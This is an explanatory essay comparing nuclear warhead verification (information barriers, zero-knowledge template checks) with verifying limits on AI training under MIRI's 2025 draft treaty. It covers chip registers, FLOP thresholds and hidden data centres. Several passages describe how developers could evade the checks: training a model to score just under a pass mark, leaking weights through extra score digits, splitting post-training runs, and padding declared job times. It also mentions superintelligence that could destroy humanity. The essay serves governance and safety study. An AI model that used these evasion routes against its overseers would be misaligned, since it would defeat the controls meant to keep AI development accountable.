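Some of the agency's methods depend on the physics of uranium. Inspectors can draw up a balance because uranium does not multiply, so if 10 kg leaves one plant, 10 kg should turn up elsewhere. A similar balance for AI would not reveal that someone had secretly copied a model's weights, because the original would still be in place. The grade of uranium is also harder to fake than a model's test score.

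Most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb is already done by the time uranium reaches the grade used in power stations. The same may be true of an AI model that can help design a pathogen, if most of the effort goes into general training and only a little into specialised training in the dangerous area. The breakout time could then be days, even for a developer that had kept strictly to the limit until then. AI has no equivalent of the formula for separative work, so the parties would have to estimate breakout time by experiment, giving a team a permitted model and measuring how long the team takes to turn it into a forbidden one.

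Section T is the closest precedent here for limits on AI research and code, but its target was narrower because few people have an innocent reason to simulate a nuclear bomb. Limits on training better AI models would affect thousands of companies that have innocent reasons to do so. A break in monitoring would also do more damage under an AI agreement, because a developer could make a hidden copy of a model in an afternoon, whereas Iran needed years without inspectors to build up a large unrecorded stock of rotors.

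## Measuring a secret object against a threshold: warhead inspection trials

Iran's government now treats inspections as a danger to itself. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this kind of fear is the main obstacle to arms control. Under an agreement, the monitoring state must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, but must not gain much military advantage from what it sees. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns the layout of the base, which would help someone bomb it. If any access sufficient to deter cheating also reveals too much, the two states cannot make a deal, even one that would leave both better off.

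Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits without inspections. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could monitor well enough. In the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

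The theory is better at explaining why states fail to make agreements than why agreements end. Russia had accepted inspectors for years before it left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and it left for reasons other than the inspections. Better technology does not always ease the trade-off either. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), small satellites and AI can help a state check compliance with an agreement, but the same information can give it a military advantage.

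Nuclear warheads are an extreme case because the object inspectors need to examine is itself secret. Treaties between the United States and Russia have avoided this problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers, but that doesn't work for a warhead in storage. Inspectors need some measurements to tell a real warhead from a fake, but unrestricted measurements would show them how to build one.

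### The Trilateral Initiative

Under the Trilateral Initiative, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 on a way for the agency to monitor plutonium and highly enriched uranium from weapons programmes while the material still had its secret shape and composition. The United States had opened 12 tonnes of such material to the agency in 1993, but could take it back at any time. Monitoring under the initiative would be permanent. A leak of these secrets would have had legal as well as military consequences, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other states build a bomb.

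The three parties considered checking whether each object really was a warhead, as Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, recounts in *The Trilateral Initiative*. They decided that this would put too many secrets at risk and settled for a weaker claim about what was in the container. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, list the three attributes that the object had to have:

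- It contains plutonium.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1.
- The mass of plutonium is above an agreed minimum.

The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 distinguishes weapons plutonium from the plutonium in spent power-reactor fuel, which contains more plutonium-240. A gamma-ray detector can measure the ratio because each isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies. To find the mass, the device also counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split on their own and release several neutrons at once, and the rate of these bursts indicates how much plutonium-240 is present. If the device finds 120 g of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.06, the object must also contain 2,000 g of plutonium-239, for a total of about 2.1 kg. If the agreed minimum is 2 kg, the object passes. Inspectors see only a green light, not the ratio or the masses.

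The information barrier is the set of measures that keep those numbers inside the equipment. Its designers put the detectors and computers in shielded enclosures that block radio signals. The computers had no hard drives and held secret data only in memory that is erased when it loses power. If anyone opened the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cut the power. Operators could only press a few switches, and the only output was yes or no.

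The parties also needed to decide how many objects to check. They never formally adopted a standard, but in practice they planned their samples around a diversion of about 1% of the stock, which they thought could matter strategically. In a large stock where 1% of the containers are fakes, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one:

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

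According to Shea, Russia and the United States were close to settling on a model agreement by November 2001. Presidents Bush and Putin were less interested than their predecessors, and in 2002 the parties declared the initiative a success and closed it. Neither country had signed an agreement based on it when Shea wrote about it several years later. The final report said there was no technical obstacle to inspections, which was optimistic, since there was not yet an inspection device that both countries had built and tested.

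### Why each side distrusts the machine

The host, the state that owns the object, worries that the measuring machine will leak the object's secrets, while the inspector worries that someone has rigged the machine to always show a pass. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) calls the host's check of the machine *certification* and the inspector's check *authentication*. Both checks have to succeed, and a change that makes one easier can make the other harder.

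Designers of warhead inspection instruments left out the diagnostic screens that an IAEA inspector normally uses to check whether an instrument is working, because the screens might display secrets. American engineers built two prototypes, which they demonstrated in 1999 and 2000. Langner and colleagues report that both developed faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see what was wrong. The instrument could show error codes to the host alone, but inspectors would then need proof that the host was not tampering with the machine while reading them.

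Authentication is also difficult because inspectors usually test an instrument on samples whose contents they have checked themselves, and they cannot check the secret objects, which would be the best samples. They have to use unclassified plutonium instead, which may behave quite differently in the detector. An electronic simulator that imitates the detector's pulses could help, because inspectors could test the instrument without relying on the host's samples.

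The designers found one good defence against a rigged machine. The machine has an open mode, in which inspectors can see all the data from unclassified samples, and a secure mode for secret objects. The measuring equipment receives no signal about which mode is on, so anyone who wanted it to give false results only in secure mode would have to make it recognise the object from the measurement itself.

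Work on the device continued after the initiative ended. According to Smith's bibliography *AVNG*, the United States paid for the final version and the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built it. VNIIEF demonstrated it in 2009, more than eleven years after the experts had started work. In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, Luke (2010) thinks the project took much too long, delayed by staff turnover, budgets and policy. He also takes it as proof that adversaries can design such a machine together if they agree on a narrow task and their engineers talk often. The AVNG's engineers met twice a year in the early stages and spoke by telephone every month.

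### Attributes and templates

If an attribute check requires at least 2 kg of plutonium and a warhead contains 4 kg, the host can remove almost half the plutonium and still pass. As Glaser and colleagues point out, the host knows exactly which diversions will go undetected once the parties set the thresholds. Any sufficiently large piece of weapons plutonium also passes, even if it isn't a warhead.

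A *template* check compares the object with a reference warhead. The machine measures both in detail and reports whether they match, so it can detect missing plutonium and tell one type of warhead from another. But the machine handles much more sensitive data, and if the host supplies a fake as the reference, every matching fake will pass. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a critique from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, note that all the objects could match one another and still be equivalent to an empty container.

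Inspectors might solve this by taking the reference from a weapon in service, because a state is unlikely to put fake warheads on its own missiles. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a plan in which inspectors visit a missile base unannounced and, together with their hosts, remove a randomly chosen weapon under joint guard. This seems the most convincing option, although it requires a nuclear power to let foreigners choose one of its deployed weapons. Both sides must then guard the reference for as long as the inspections continue.

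### A match without a measurement

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) describes a method meant to compare warheads without recording any secret data that a barrier would have to protect. The method borrows from cryptography the idea of a *zero-knowledge proof*, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

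The method fires neutrons at the warhead, and an array of detectors behind it counts those that get through. Together, these counts would form a picture of the warhead's interior, so the host secretly preloads each detector with a count equal to the number of neutrons the warhead will block. If a detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way and 300 with the warhead in place, the host preloads it with 700. The inspector sees a total of 1,000 on every detector, which she knew in advance, so she learns nothing about the warhead.

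A host with a fake warhead could preload the detector to suit the fake. To prevent this, the protocol requires the host to prepare two preloaded detectors and lets the inspector choose which to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. For example, a host whose fake lets 450 neutrons through might prepare one detector with 700 counts and another with 550.

| | Reference warhead (300 get through) | Fake (450 get through) |
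|---|---|---|
| Detector preloaded with 700 | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| Detector preloaded with 550 | 850 | 1,000 |

If the inspector chooses the pairing the host hoped for, both totals are 1,000 and the fake passes. With the other pairing, both totals are wrong. The fake has a 50% chance of passing one round, but only a $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%, chance of passing five in a row. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

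Random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. Neutron counts vary by roughly their square root, so a count of 1,000 typically varies by about 32. If the host loaded exactly 700 counts every time, only the 300 from the inspection would vary, by about 17. An inspector who repeated the measurement often enough could infer the 300 from that variation. The host therefore has to create the preload with a real neutron beam, whose own variation brings the variation in the total back up to about 32.

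### What the laboratory trials tested

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of the method on blocks of aluminium and steel instead of a warhead. The detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they needed no electronics that could be hacked or made to store secrets. The researchers arranged five-centimetre cubes under an aluminium hood and used seven detectors, each expected to reach a total of about 1,200 bubbles.

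When the pattern of cubes matched the reference, the bubble counts varied around that total as chance would predict. The researchers then tried four fakes. Three were easy to identify. One had the pattern swapped from left to right, one had an extra steel cube and one had a steel cube missing. The fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, gave a less clear result. A genuine object would give a result at least that unusual about 1.3% of the time, and the researchers recommended a stricter criterion or more measurements.

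They also calculated the odds for a host with nine fakes and one genuine reference. If the inspector assigns ten preloads at random, the chance that the only genuine preload goes to the reference is one in ten. If a wrong pairing escapes notice 10% of the time, the host's chance of success is at most

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$$

The chance of cheating undetected may be low enough to deter a state that would lose a lot if caught, and further rounds would reduce it. The experiment used only one angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material.

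Two materials can block fast neutrons equally well, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on this problem. *Isotopes* are forms of an element with different atomic weights, and each absorbs radiation most strongly at its own energies. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reports a trial that used this property with gamma rays, and Engel and Danagoulian used it with neutrons. In their method, the host puts a filter of secret composition in the beam, and the inspector sees only the combined effect of filter and object. They describe their experiment as a proof of feasibility.

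The Sandia critics' objection applies mainly to the preloaded detectors. A correct match reveals nothing, but if the object is slightly out of line with the preload, its edges begin to show in the counts. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector sees the whole preload, which is in effect a negative of the warhead. Inspectors would also want to see the machine reject a fake before they trusted it, and that demonstration could expose secrets too. One remedy is to mix the counts from all detectors so that nobody knows which detector each count came from, but Marleau and colleagues were not sure that even this would be safe.

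They also thought that each measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, so inspectors probably could not make many more than a few dozen per warhead. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, a later simulation study, suggests that a pulsed neutron source could cut this to under a second, but that much more research is needed. Other researchers have tried to make the detectors easier to trust. In the scheme of *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, the inspector makes the detectors and records how each one scatters laser light, a pattern nobody can copy. The host may X-ray all of them and take apart a random selection.

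*Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* concluded in 2023 that researchers had not fully worked out the best protocol. No known treaty uses any of these methods. Finding a trusted reference remains as much a political problem as a technical one.

### Testing a secret AI model

An AI developer is in a similar position to the state with the warhead, because it may have to show that a model stays below a limit without letting anyone copy the weights. The jointly checked data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could run such a test. The host would load its encrypted model, and the inspectors would load their secret questions. The machines would then run the test, release the grade and erase everything else.

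This is an attribute check that uses a score instead of plutonium mass. It has the same loophole as the plutonium check, because a developer who knows the pass mark can train a model to score just below it. Checks at the data centre also cannot establish whether the score measures real capability.

The grade could also leak information. If the inspectors' program reported a score to 15 decimal places, they could use the last ten to smuggle out pieces of the weights. The parties would have to restrict the output, ideally to pass or fail. Two hundred such results contain at most 200 bits, less than a page of the model's answers. The host would also want to examine the grading program, though not the questions, and the inspectors would want to be sure that the host could not recover the questions afterwards.

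Even a series of harmless-looking results might leak information when combined with other evidence. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that regular reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if analysts combine them with data on electricity use and hiring. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. He describes a vicious circle in which a state that fears leaks restricts its data, its rival grows more suspicious and demands more access, and the fear of leaks increases. He recommends testing how much a system leaks when someone queries it repeatedly. Recent research has measured and reduced leaks, but only in six limited verification tasks.

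Some of the parts exist. OpenMined, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated joint inspection of code that runs on private data, and some AI chips can already protect data while processing it. However, Baker and colleagues treat the small jointly secured clusters as still to be built by states, and expect that states will be able to get around technical checks until research has progressed a good deal. Harack and colleagues' optimistic estimate for data centres assumes five years of serious work.

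The AVNG's history is a reason for caution about that estimate. Its designers gave it hardly any software and no hard drives so that both sides could check every part, and it still took more than a decade. A cluster that can run a leading AI model contains chips with billions of transistors, made by companies that one or both sides may distrust. But the AVNG's delays were partly political, and the large AI industry already pays for secure computing.

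Cryptographers can also prove some facts about a computation without a trusted building. The Sandia critics note that such proofs can confirm any computation in principle, but that confirming even a fairly simple one could take hours or days. That would be a serious obstacle for a large model, so a secure data centre looks more practical, at least until the proofs become much faster.

### Is it the same model?

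A pass is of little use if the developer tests one model and offers another to the public. Inspectors therefore need a template check to confirm that the two match, and part of this is easy for software. During the test, the machines can compute a *cryptographic hash* of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number and that does not reveal the weights. Any later copy with the same hash is almost certainly identical. The tested model serves as the reference, so inspectors don't need to get one from a missile base, as they would for a warhead.

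The chips might be running a different file from the one the hash identifies, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking the chips' work. The developer would keep records of what its chips did, and physically secured chips would rerun a sample of that work. If the tested model gives the same answers to the same requests, it probably produced the original answers. As with the preloaded detectors, inspectors should choose the sample only after the developer has committed to the records.

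The comparison is difficult because a model often generates words partly at random, and small rounding differences between chips can change an answer. Engineers would have to record the random choices and control the rounding, or accept small mismatches that a cheat could exploit.

Sampling works well for detecting a wholesale swap of the tested model for an untested one. If an untested model produces 1% of the answers in the records, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including one, as with the fake containers. If it produces one answer in a million, inspectors need a sample of about three million for the same chance, and a few answers about a pathogen may be enough for a weapons programme.

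A developer could also leave the forbidden answers out of its records. Baker and colleagues propose devices that intercept the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare the traffic with what the developer declared. These devices would help only in data centres that inspectors know about. To find hidden chips, inspectors would have to monitor computing power itself.

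## Training limited by computing power: the draft agreement on superintelligence

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty that would limit the computing power used to train AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they think AI far more capable than people could wipe out humanity, and they want to stop anyone from building it until people know how to do so safely. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. But they wrote out all fifteen articles and put numbers on most of the limits, so readers can work out how the rules would operate and where they would fail.

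The draft agreement would ban *artificial superintelligence*, defined as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what each model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. They therefore chose training compute, measured in FLOP, as a proxy and added a counting rule, which requires the parties to assume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, whatever the developer's stated purpose.

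### Free, monitored and banned training

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | Free, with no report |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned |

Sixteen H100s, a common AI chip from the American company Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach the monitoring line and two years to reach the ban line. The ban line is low by the industry's standards. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025, including V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues put the line there because they did not expect models below it to be dangerous with the methods of the time, and they wanted to leave some margin in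 case those methods improved.

The draft would let people keep running existing models. Anyone can download the weights of many of them, so a ban on their use would be unenforceable. The draft instead limits how much developers can change them. It treats any training of a model older than the treaty as *post-training*, which it bans above $10^{23}$ FLOP. A company could adjust an old model for a new task but could not retrain it on a large scale.

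The post-training limit applies to each run, and the articles have no rule for counting several runs on the same model. A developer could do 100 runs of $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP on one model, each too small to report, and use nine times the limit in total. A final text would have to apply the limit to the combined compute of all post-training runs on a model.

A developer that wants to train in the monitored band must first hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP the run will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the code may use only methods from an agreed list. During training, a new technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model, test them and order a pause if it finds something worrying. The body can also approve larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

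Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, two of which would regulate training from $10^{25}$ FLOP and ban it above $10^{27}$. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about four months, which makes it far easier to notice. But the higher limit would also let developers train models with a thousand times as much computation as MIRI's draft allows, and nobody knows which limit is safe.

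### Two governments with a veto

An Executive Council would run the treaty. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every decision. They would appoint the head of the technical body, who could change the FLOP limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is much faster than amending a treaty, and a limit on AI would probably need to change that quickly.

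Both governments would also run their own verification efforts, and the technical body would have to share everything it learns with both. A variant of the article on chip checks, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, would give this work to a single international agency instead. The November draft seems more realistic about whom Washington and Beijing would believe, but smaller countries would have little say in judging whether the treaty was working.

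The veto does the most damage to challenge inspections. Any party can request one, but the council must approve it by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. A veto would itself raise suspicion, but the government that requested the inspection would learn nothing new about the site. The Iran deal handled this better, since five of eight votes were enough for approval and Iran had no veto. After approval, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each country accepts at most 20 such visits a year and can reject individual inspectors.

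Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path to the agreement, because they do not expect anyone to sign all of it at once. It starts with joint declarations, including a promise not to strike first at power grids or hospitals with AI-driven cyber attacks. The two governments would then set up secure channels between officials, describe their most consequential systems to each other every year in confidence, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and try out the checks only after these steps. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 belongs to the early part of this path.

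### How inspectors would check the chips

The checks would start with an inventory. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to move every *covered chip cluster* to a declared site and give the technical body a register of these clusters. A cluster is covered if its capacity or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would count, but two would not. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would have to update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, which would stop owners from writing chips off and repairing them in secret.

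Owners could keep their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters would have to move them into larger buildings and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Inspectors would start with the biggest clusters, because they can break the limits fastest and are the easiest to find. The table gives the timetable from the draft's appendix, along with the time a cluster of each size would need to reach the two thresholds if its chips ran at half their top speed.

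| Size in H100s | Time to $10^{22}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | Never |

The two-year period for the smallest clusters is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the treaty text. The longer period is surely more realistic, since universities and small firms own many of these clusters and governments have no list of them.

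To keep the inventory complete, inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the declared site. This is the easiest part of the scheme because few companies supply what chipmakers need. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips. In future, the chips might also report their own location.

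Inspectors with cameras would stay at the declared sites, because a chip's location doesn't reveal how it is being used. Their main task would be to distinguish training new models, which the treaty limits, from running old ones, which it allows. One method is to limit the links between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to the outside.

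The method works because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its weights. If a model has 100 billion weights and each correction takes two bytes, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes and takes about a minute over a link of 25 gigabits per second. A large training run needs many thousands of exchanges, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting. Running a finished model sends out only text, which needs a tiny fraction of that capacity. Inspectors can check a cable without seeing any code, which makes this one of the least intrusive methods available. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, and the draft would restrict research on these techniques partly for this reason.

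Another method is to account for the chips' time. The operator declares every job, and inspectors rerun a sample of them in a jointly verified facility. If the declared jobs fill all of the chips' time, none is left for a secret training run.

The margin for error is small. A site with 1,000 H100s has about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, and each chip does about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. The share of that capacity that a banned run would need is

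$$\frac{10^{24}}{1{,}000 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 7.8 \times 10^{6}} \approx 13\%$$

Inspectors would therefore have to account for at least 87% of the site's time, which sounds feasible. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the banned run needs only 0.13% of the time, so they would have to account for more than 99.8%. This makes the largest data centres the hardest to audit, although they are also the easiest to find.

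An operator can also create spare time by exaggerating how long a job takes. If engineers declare 100 hours for a job they can finish in 80, they have 20 hours for something else, and the job will still give the right answer when inspectors rerun it. To catch this, inspectors would need to know how fast the best engineers could have done the work, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

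If the technical body cannot get enough assurance about a set of chips, the draft requires the owner to switch them off and inspectors to keep confirming that they are off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable even in the worst case, because someone can cut the power to a whole building from one point. A shutdown would be expensive for a company that had broken no rule. The draft also allows lighter checks at sensitive places such as military and intelligence data centres, even though a rival would expect to find a secret project there.

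### Six layers and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues sort the possible checks into six layers and think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Keep a log of what each chip runs | Neither side may trust the chips' makers, and old chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the links between chips | Compare the traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
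| Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters | Check that the declared work adds up to the total | Inspectors also need a secure cluster to rerun jobs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Bring out inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Spy on the other side | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

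Several weak layers can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. Suppose each layer has only a 30% chance of catching a certain violation. The chance that at least one of the six catches it is

$$1 - 0.7^6 \approx 88\%$$

It falls to about 66% with only the last three layers, which rely on people. The layers may also fail together. Taps and sensors both depend on secure clusters to analyse the evidence, so a flaw in the clusters could defeat both. A project with a small and loyal staff would make both whistleblower programmes and interviews less effective.

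States could start with the layers that rely on people. Baker and colleagues say these need relatively little preparation, while the technical layers still depend on further research. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. They think engineers could take less than two years to design and test a secure processor that monitors an AI chip, and could then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods they reviewed need years of work.

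Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers for how long security features inside the chips would take. The estimate is two to five years for a version that would hold up against a capable state that fears being caught, and months for a weaker version. Scher and colleagues did not shorten the estimate because they knew of no significant progress in the year after it was made.

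Other researchers have started to rate the methods one by one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point feasibility scale, and some get two ratings because one version is closer to use than another. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates 20 ways to govern models while people are using them, from ready today to not possible. One of these is to monitor the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. MIRI's draft offers little for governing models in use, because its limits apply to training.

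### How fast the proxy drifts

Even with perfect inspections, a FLOP limit loses its meaning over time as researchers find better algorithms and data. If the FLOP needed for a fixed ability fall by a factor of $r$ each year, the ability that now takes $10^{24}$ FLOP will take only $10^{22}$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln r} \text{ years}$$

At that point, a developer could legally train a model as capable as one at today's ban line without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues set $r$ at 3, based on a 2024 study of past algorithmic progress by Ho and others, which gives 4.2 years. If progress is faster now, that point will come sooner. The rates of 16 and 60 in the table below are assumptions, included to show how much the result depends on $r$.

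The formula also leaves out the gains from training a finished model further and from giving it more computing time for each problem. The draft's training limits do not count this extra computing time. Suppose that the two gains together match those from a five-fold or ten-fold increase in the original training.

| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Years, algorithms only | Years, with a 5-fold gain | Years, with a 10-fold gain |
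|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A one-off gain matters most when progress is otherwise slow. These gains vary widely between tasks, so using a single factor for all of them is a simplification. More computing time may help a model with mathematics much more than with recalling facts about a virus.

Higher limits would not slow the drift. The lines at $10^{25}$ and $10^{27}$ FLOP in other proposals are likewise a factor of 100 apart, so the same 4.2 years apply. The drift also begins before any agreement is signed, because the draft's numbers reflect the algorithms of mid-2025. At the 3-fold rate, the ability associated with the ban line in the draft would take only about a third as much computation by mid-2026.

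The limits would also weaken before the 4.2 years are up. A cluster of 16 H100s, which the treaty does not regulate, needs two years to reach today's ban threshold. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell 3-fold each year, the same cluster could reach that ability in 81 days two years from now, and in 27 days three years from now. The owner would still have to report such a run, because it would exceed $10^{22}$ FLOP, but nobody would be monitoring the chips.

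Progress may not be steady, either. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, according to the study by Ho and others. That equals almost two years of progress at the usual rate. Inspectors might not hear of the next such invention until someone has used it.

The parties could lower the lines each year to keep up, and the treaty's technical body would test models from the monitored band to see when this was necessary. But they would also have to lower the cut-off for chip clusters. A hundredfold reduction would take it from 16 H100s to about a sixth of one. MIRI's *Summary* puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so inspectors would have to monitor machines that people own at home. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

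They conclude that the treaty has to slow the research itself. The draft restricts work on better general training methods, training across scattered sites and more efficient AI chips. If these restrictions cut the yearly fall from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, the 4.2 years would become more than 11. A ban on research is much harder to verify than a count of chips, and the part of the draft that inspectors can check well depends on such a ban.

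Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reaches the same view of the proxy by a different argument. He assumes a cap on training computation similar to MIRI's and notes that AI would keep improving under it through better data and algorithms. A cap alone gains time, and how much depends on how fast researchers work around it.

The computing power used to run models could cause a deeper problem. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would need to add more intrusive controls on use to its controls on training once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm simply by running, or that could automate much of AI research. In August 2025 they thought that existing models did not obviously have such abilities. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so any government that took up the draft would have to reassess whether models have these abilities.

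### Sites that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into tracking new chips, controlling the chips at monitored sites, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to require less computing power.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that are unusually large for such a small building. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test set, but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

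Electricity records have the same weakness. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. But it has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smallest of these.

Computing sites far too small for satellites to find reliably could reach the ban threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach it in 12 days, and in a year could reach about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, thirty times the limit. According to MIRI, developers had trained only about 30 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by 2025.

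Such a site could also draw on plenty of chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace most of the other 4.5 million, but about a million would still be unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone.

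The best reply is that one hidden site need not ruin the treaty. The treaty deliberately sets its ban threshold low, so a small violation may produce a model no better than those already in use. Hidden chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and the owner cannot replace them if inspectors control the factories. Inspectors under the European treaty on conventional forces could likewise miss a small violation without serious harm. Unlike an extra tank, however, a hidden cluster can do more each year as algorithms improve, so the reply is strong only if the research restrictions hold.

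### Leaks, cheating and lost benefits

Better monitoring can also make other verification problems worse, through the cycle of leaks and suspicion that Daley describes. MIRI's draft would create many reports of the kind he worries about. Each government would get the other's full list of chip clusters every 90 days, including how the chips are connected, as well as all inspection results. From a few years of these reports, analysts could learn how fast the other side was building and where it was concentrating its effort.

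The list would also show where to attack the chips. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in this, because chips in known places are easier to disable if a state breaks the treaty, and the draft allows cyber attacks and even military force against AI hardware as a last resort. After the strikes on Iran's declared nuclear sites, a government might see the list mainly as a set of targets.

The draft includes some protection against leaks. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices from a training site, and no party gets access to another's models without the owner's permission. Sensitive sites can have more automatic checks and fewer foreign visitors. These rules probably help protect commercial secrets, but they do not break Daley's circle, because a rival that sees less of a military data centre has more reason to suspect it.

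Scher and colleagues expect sceptics in both the United States and China to object that the other country would cheat. Their draft therefore does not require either government to trust the other. Each has its own inspectors and spies, and the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers. They also argue that a state would gain nothing by cheating, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill the cheating state's people too.

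That last argument works only on leaders who believe it. A government that expects to control its superintelligence would see a large benefit in building it first, and would want to believe that it could keep control. The objection about cheating is therefore partly a disagreement about how dangerous superintelligence is, which inspections cannot settle. Verification can make a secret project slower, smaller and more likely to be discovered. That may be enough to deter a government that is only mildly tempted, though the deterrent would be more convincing if that government could not veto inspections of its own sites.

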